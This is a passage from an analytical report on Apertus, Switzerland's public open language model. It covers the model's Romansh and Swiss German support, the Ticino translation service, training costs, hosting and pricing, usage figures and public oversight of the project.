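3. Apertus then learned to translate the German back into the original text, in the variety it came from.

The advantage is that any translation mistakes end up in the German input, while Apertus learns to produce the original Romansh text. The team used 5,000 examples per variety, or 30,000 in all.

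Bilingual raters then scored translations from German into Sursilvan. Version 1.5 received 77.1 points out of 100, up from 51.8 for version 1.0, as persoenlich.com reported in *Lia Rumantscha* (2026). The improvement is large, and bilingual raters' judgments are better evidence than an automatic score. But the test covered only one of six Romansh varieties, and some of the gain may come from the trillions of other tokens that version 1.5 trained on.

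Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for the Romansh language, attributes the progress to its work with the University of Zurich. The university had built a translation system called Alas for the organisation, and the Apertus team used training material and research from that project. Lia Rumantscha now hopes to supply more text by digitising printed and handwritten documents. It also has voice recordings that might one day let Apertus speak Romansh.

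This cooperation is good evidence for Schlag's argument, because a small language community was able to contribute its own texts and knowledge to Apertus, a general model, and then measure the result. The team published the 30,000 examples, so Meta or Alibaba could train on them too, and Romansh speakers might gain more from that than from any single model.

### Swiss German

Swiss German is a group of dialects without a standard spelling. People write it as they say it, so "I'm going home" might be "Ich gang hei" in Zurich and "I ga hei" in Bern. They write dialect mostly in private messages and use standard German for newspapers, laws and school. A web crawl therefore picks up little dialect, and the dialect it does pick up has several spellings for the same word. Tokenizers also tend to split unfamiliar spellings into more tokens, so a sentence in dialect probably takes more computation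 to process than the same sentence in standard German.

The post-training data for version 1.0 included 6,179 Swiss German examples, less than a seventh of the number for Romansh, although several million people speak Swiss German. The project nevertheless claims "strong support" for both Romansh and Swiss German dialects in the standing instructions for version 1.5 on LM Studio, an application for running models on one's own computer. Those instructions specify how the model should describe itself and are not evidence of what it can do.

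There is much less evidence of that kind for Swiss German than for Romansh. Winkler mentioned that Apertus was supposed to handle Swiss German but did not try it, and the back-translation study for version 1.5 covered only Romansh. Understanding dialect is probably easier for the model than writing it. Many dialect words resemble standard German ones, which appear in huge numbers in Apertus's training data, and a reply in standard German will suit most users because they are used to reading it. To write dialect well, the model would have to keep to one region's forms, and because there is no agreed spelling, only speakers of that dialect could judge the result.

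Speech may matter more than writing for Swiss German, which is mainly spoken. Version 1.5 accepts audio, and Xu and colleagues list speech recognition in languages with little data as one of its strengths.

### Ticino's translation service

The Canton of Ticino, one of two Swiss cantons where Italian is an official language, uses the model for translation. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026), the canton's staff translate between Italian, German, French, Spanish, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. Many of the documents contain private information. Employees may use online translators such as DeepL, but they must follow data protection rules and, where necessary, remove identifying details by hand. The new service runs on processors in the canton's own data centre, so employees don't have to remove these details. Swissinfo reports that the migration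 office benefits most because it handles personal documents in many languages.

Artificialy built the service on the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.0. It fine-tuned the model in several stages on increasingly selective data, ending with human translations and feedback. These are the company's own benchmark scores:

| Model | Score, percent |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B before fine-tuning | 90.0 |
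| Llama Scout | 91.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 92.0 |
| Apertus 8B after fine-tuning | 94.0 |

EPFL does not explain what the percentages measure. Fine-tuning added four points, more than the gap between any two of the untuned models, so a fine-tuned Llama might have done as well. EPFL also gives no score for Mixtral, the Mistral model that Artificialy's tool had used until then. Still, a small model that the canton can run on its own machines scored higher than much larger ones, which supports Schlag's view that many users need only a model that is good enough.

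The Swiss AI Initiative announced the service in March 2026, and about 100 employees who translate every day were due to try it first. The service was in use by the time of the July release announcement, but the benchmark scores date from before the staff trial. The six languages that EPFL names all have plenty of text online, so even a good result in Ticino would be weak evidence of performance in Romansh or the hundreds of smaller languages in the training data.

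Luca Gambardella, Artificialy's chief executive, said Apertus's good benchmark results were a prerequisite for choosing it. Rudi Belotti, who is responsible for systems and user support at the canton's computer centre, said its full openness was another important reason for switching. Confidentiality does not explain the choice, since Mixtral could run in the same data centre. Belotti also said that the canton felt obliged to use ethical software, and that Apertus was trained on data "released for AI training". That goes too far, because the project's opt-out rule does not require explicit permission from website owners. But the canton can look up which data Apertus was trained on, which it could not do with Mixtral.

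## AI as public infrastructure: computing, access and oversight

Ticino can keep its translations private because the canton has a data centre where it can run Apertus. Most people and companies don't, so a free model is of little use to them unless somebody else runs it. Schlag described Apertus as "built for the public good" in the launch announcement of September 2025. When he later put AI "on par with power and networks", he was describing how much a country needs it. That leaves open who should own it, since private companies run a lot of critical infrastructure.

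Joshua Tan, lead maintainer of the non-profit Public AI, went further in the same announcement, calling Apertus the best proof yet that AI can be public infrastructure "like highways, water, or electricity". Roads and water pipes count as public infrastructure when the public pays for them, anyone can use them, someone is responsible for maintaining them, and the people in charge answer to voters. Apertus clearly has public funding, but its access, maintenance and accountability are less settled.

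### What the training cost

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders interviewed Schlag and Tan in November 2025. They report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) that CSCS added 2,688 nodes holding nearly 11,000 Nvidia processors to its computing cluster in 2024. The Swiss AI Initiative received grants of ten million GPU-hours a year on Alps (one GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour). Alps could deliver about 94 million GPU-hours a year if it ran nonstop, so the grants amount to roughly a tenth of its capacity.

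Schlag said that the final training run took 6 million GPU-hours and the whole project, including experiments, perhaps 10 million. His slides list 4,096 processors for three months, which would be almost 9 million GPU-hours if they ran without interruption. The lower figure for the final run is consistent with this if the run had pauses or used fewer processors some of the time, and another of his slides lists "up to" 4,096.

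Sanders and Schneier estimate the cost of computing at $36 million to $100 million, assuming that a cloud company would charge $6 to $10 per GPU-hour. Their range combines the final run at the low rate with the whole project at the high one:

| | At $6 an hour | At $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, 6 million GPU-hours | $36 million | $60 million |
| Whole project, 10 million GPU-hours | $60 million | $100 million |

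A fairer estimate of the cost of developing such a model is therefore $60 million to $100 million, excluding salaries. About 20 research staff worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 other people contributed less time.

Switzerland did not pay this bill, since it already owned the computer, Alps. However, Apertus used computing time that could have gone to other work. New supercomputers usually fill up gradually, but CSCS director Thomas Schulthess told Netzwoche that Alps was full practically from the start, partly because of Apertus. Weather forecasters, chemists, materials scientists and astrophysicists use the same machine. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledged to Swissinfo that the allocation of this computing time is "not without debate".

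### Public computing in Europe

Schlag wants Europe to build computing centres that are open to researchers. He also expects that public bodies will soon be able to afford what only large companies could until now. The cost of Apertus supports this expectation for models of a given size. But Sanders and Schneier say that its 70 billion parameters make it about as large as the models Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba made in 2023, and they put frontier models at many trillions of parameters. Public bodies can probably afford models of the size that companies were building a few years ago.

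Other European projects rely on public money and public computers. OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM both have EU support. Spain trained ALIA at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center to specialise in the country's co-official languages, and first released it in January 2025. It drew criticism, and a version better at following instructions came out that December. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, trained Apertus on its own national supercomputer. The team therefore didn't have to negotiate with partner governments, but one small country had to supply the computing.

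Tan told Sanders and Schneier that he doubts most countries have the capacity or interest to build a large model with their own resources. Singapore's SEA-LION project, for example, began by training small models from scratch on permissively licensed data, but most later versions adapted open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. A version based on Apertus gives the project a public foundation again without Singapore having to pay for pretraining.

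This division of labour seems the most promising form of public AI, because pretraining is expensive and the weights cost almost nothing to copy. It also means Swiss taxpayers pay for a benefit to everyone else. Sanders and Schneier expect that to be hard to justify to voters when governments talk about sovereignty. Martin Jaggi told ti&m that open projects need to collaborate more across borders, for instance by sharing expensive processors.

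Schulthess goes further in Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*, arguing that computing capacity should move abroad while Switzerland concentrates its local resources on innovative pilot projects. If large training runs moved too, the next Apertus would depend on another country's electricity and laws as well as on American processors.

### Why most users need a host

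Storing a weight at the usual precision takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so the 70 billion weights of the larger Apertus fill 140 GB. A server needs at least two data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each to hold them. At 4 bits per weight, the model shrinks to 35 GB but loses some quality.

Schlag has said that no laptop can run the large model. This is right in practice for the 16-bit version, and an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot hold even the 4-bit version, which takes up 35 GB. But a few expensive laptops can hold the 4-bit version because they have 64 GB or more that the graphics processor can use. The laptop has to read all 35 GB to produce each token, so if its memory delivers 400 GB per second, it can write at most about 11 tokens per second, which is enough for one patient person but not for an office.

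The 8-billion-parameter model is much easier to run. It needs 16 GB of memory at full precision and 4 GB at 4 bits, and Liip reports that people have run it on a laptop graphics processor with 8 GB. Anyone with such a machine can download the model and run it offline, which is the only way to use it without a host.

### Swisscom's offer

Swisscom was supposed to be the main Swiss host. The state owns just over half of the company, which also helps fund the Swiss AI Initiative. At the launch, Swisscom gave business customers access to Apertus through its Swiss AI Platform and promised a dedicated interface to participants in a series of hackathons. The announcement included no offer for private customers, although Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) told people in Switzerland that they could try Apertus through Swisscom.

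In February 2026, Swisscom's *Swiss AI Platform* still listed Apertus among the models that companies could call from their own software. The models ran on Nvidia hardware in Switzerland. The platform's web page gave no price for Apertus.

Swisscom chose American models for its own chatbots. Three weeks after the Apertus launch, Swisscom (2025) introduced myAI, an assistant for the general public that runs Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on Amazon's cloud. The basic version is free, and Swisscom set the Pro price at CHF 14.90 a month from 2026. In February 2026, Swisscom launched an assistant for companies and wrote in *Swiss AI Assistant* (2026) that it would later offer further models, "including the large, open Swiss LLM Apertus". In April, the *Swiss AI Assistant* product page still listed OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120b as the underlying model. Companies paid CHF 149 a month for up to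 10 users, CHF 399 for up to 40 and CHF 799 for up to 100.

Swisscom, the project's strategic partner, sells the company assistant and runs the American model behind it in its own data centres, so the data stays in Switzerland. Customers therefore get Swiss hosting without a Swiss model.

### Public AI, Proton and the other hosts

Public AI comes closest to a public service. Anyone can use it to chat with the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 without logging in, and with the larger version after opening a free account. According to Public AI's *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025), the service relies on donated computing, and Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation fund the team.

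For September 2025, Public AI set aside 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in more than five countries, which it compared to what a city the size of Geneva uses. This equals about 160 GPUs running all month. The final training run took more than 50 times as many GPU-hours, but hosts need a similar amount to September's every month for as long as people use the model. Donors can also stop giving. According to Sanders and Schneier, Public AI planned to look into advertising, usage fees and premium subscriptions.

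Commercial hosts charge by the token. Infomaniak's *Simple and flexible pricing*, the Swiss company's price list, allows a direct comparison between Apertus and other open models on the same company's service. The last column applies the prices to 1,000 questions, each with 16,000 tokens of source text and an answer of 500 tokens:

| Model at Infomaniak, November 2026 | Input, CHF per million tokens | Output, CHF per million tokens | 1,000 questions, CHF |
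|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 0.70 | 2.50 | 12.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3.40 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.80 | 3.60 | 14.60 |

Safe Swiss Cloud's *Private AI Pricing* lists nearly the same rates for Apertus 70B, CHF 0.712 and CHF 2.553, with a minimum charge of CHF 95 a month. The price is high because Apertus uses all 70 billion parameters for every token. The Mistral and Qwen models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Qwen model, for example, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion. Jaggi told ti&m that the next full version of Apertus will also be a mixture of experts. Until then, anyone who chooses Apertus 70B for public-interest reasons pays about three and a half times as much as for Mistral's model.

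Universities and public computing centres also host Apertus. RWTH Aachen's *LLM Hosting* page lists Apertus 70B alongside two Mistral models. CSCS, the centre that trained Apertus, runs its own service with Apertus and models from Google, Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.AI, which suggests that some of its users want alternatives.

In September 2026, Proton made Apertus 1.5 available to tens of millions of people as one of several options in its assistant, Lumo. Anchisi reports that Lumo encrypts chats so that Proton can't read them, but that users can choose to send anonymised feedback to the researchers. Commercial developers collect such feedback from millions of users, and Schlag called it "the one ingredient that open models have been missing". Eamonn Maguire, Proton's director of AI, said a European model has to be competitive so that people use it.

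### Apertus on American clouds

Schlag warns in his talk that whoever serves a model sees every query, and his slides list Amazon and Microsoft among the places to find Apertus. Jaggi welcomed Amazon's offer, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, quotes him saying that organisations can run the model privately there, including in its Zurich region. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Swisscom, whose myAI runs on Amazon, advertises its company assistant as protected from this law, "unlike large US companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon".

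A Swiss agency that uses Apertus on Amazon's machines in Zurich still has the privacy problem Schlag describes, but it is harder to cut off. In Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*, Schlag's co-lead Antoine Bosselut warns that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could end Swiss access overnight. If Amazon ended the agency's access, the agency could move the same weights to Infomaniak or its own server, and the model would behave as before. Any open-weight model offers this protection.

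Public AI's non-profit status does not guarantee that queries stay in Switzerland. Liip describes the service as hosted within Swiss jurisdiction, but the launch post describes work spread over several countries and lists Amazon first among the partners. In October 2026, Public AI still listed Amazon, along with Intel, the Jülich Supercomputing Center in Germany and Australia's national computing facility. People with confidential documents should find out where their queries go before using the service.

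### Downloads and actual use

| Date | Downloads of Apertus | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.8 million | Schlag |
| May 2026 | over 2.7 million | Schlag |
| 2 September 2026 | over 4 million | Swissinfo |
| 29 October 2026 | over 6 million | Swissinfo |

Interest has clearly grown, but these download numbers don't measure how many people use Apertus. A company that sets up ten servers may download the model ten times, and automated software tests may download it every night. A single download can also serve a whole canton, and people who use Apertus through Lumo or Public AI don't download it at all. Part of the rise may be due to the many additional models the project released for download in the summer of 2026. Swissinfo reported in October that Apertus had overtaken Mistral, but that comparison depends heavily on which of Mistral's many models are counted.

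Jaggi concedes that the team cannot fully track use. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 external deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. These counts are a better measure than downloads, though they don't distinguish a weekend experiment from a service that people depend on.

Some of the known uses of Apertus are substantial. Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs it on its own hardware to prepare local political news for its daily newsletter, according to the July release announcement. Its journalists also built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Bajour is sharing both with other newsrooms. Jaggi lists a pilot at the Federal Supreme Court in Lausanne, applications at the University of Göttingen and more than 100 scientific publications. An internal assistant at Liip now uses version 1.5 to read a project's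 code history and draft tickets for its developers.

Jaggi also lists a pilot by the City of Zurich, but the service he points to is the open-model version of Liip's ZüriCityGPT. A public model should appeal most to public administrations, but so far the evidence that they use it regularly comes mostly from Ticino.

### Who oversees the project

Public employees build Apertus with public money, and the team hopes that Swiss authorities will use it widely. Although Sanders and Schneier favour public AI and call Apertus the most advanced public model, they argue that the project is largely independent of Swiss political institutions, so citizens have less say in it than they would expect to have in a water or electricity company. Public AI's 2025 press release had described the development process as "publicly accountable".

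The independence is deliberate. According to Sanders and Schneier, the scientists do not want the added complexity of political input or to give up decisions about their own project. Those reasons would sound weak from a power company, but there is also a good case for keeping a language model at a distance from government. Unlike water or electricity, a language model can shape what people think of the government, and a ministry that could direct the training of Apertus could influence its answers about that ministry.

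Parliament could, however, oversee the project without controlling the model's answers. It could decide how much computing time the project gets, require a minimum level of service and order independent audits. The project already has some supervision, since the ETH Board, which oversees both universities, helps fund it. But the public's only direct part in setting the model's values was the survey of about 140 residents on the Charter. The Swiss AI Initiative has said it intends to set up a broader democratic process. Jaggi told ti&m that commercial providers should not decide alone which values AI follows, and the same argument applies to three research leaders and their team.

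Companies have a more developed way to take part. In his slides, Schlag invites them to become strategic partners, who contribute to research through multi-year collaborations with a "customized research wallet". Such partnerships are normal for a university, but a public utility would have to explain how it prevents paying partners from setting its priorities.

Sanders and Schneier also object that the project does not pay the people whose writing it trains on. The team lets website owners opt out but gives nothing to those who stay in. Commercial developers have begun to buy licences, so public models may also fall behind in data quality. Apertus would have difficulty buying the same licences, because publishers who sell their archives rarely let the buyer publish them, and the team promises that outsiders can rebuild its training data. Germany and Britain, among others, use public money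 to pay authors for public library loans, and a similar fund could compensate writers without restricting the data.

Upkeep may be harder to secure than the first training run. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that maintaining a model for civic use involves many tasks that produce no publications and count for little in tenure reviews. A young researcher who spends a year fixing bugs and answering hosts' questions may therefore damage their career. Releases are already behind schedule. Jaggi spoke of a new version twice a year. Schlag had aimed to release version 1.5 in spring 2026, but it came out in late July, and version 2.0 has slipped to 2027.

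The Swiss Public Inference Utility, a cooperative set up to work with the Swiss AI Initiative, could give some of this work a permanent home outside the universities. Under Swiss law each member of a cooperative has one vote, so users who joined could influence how it runs the service. They would have no vote on what goes into the model, which the researchers would still decide.
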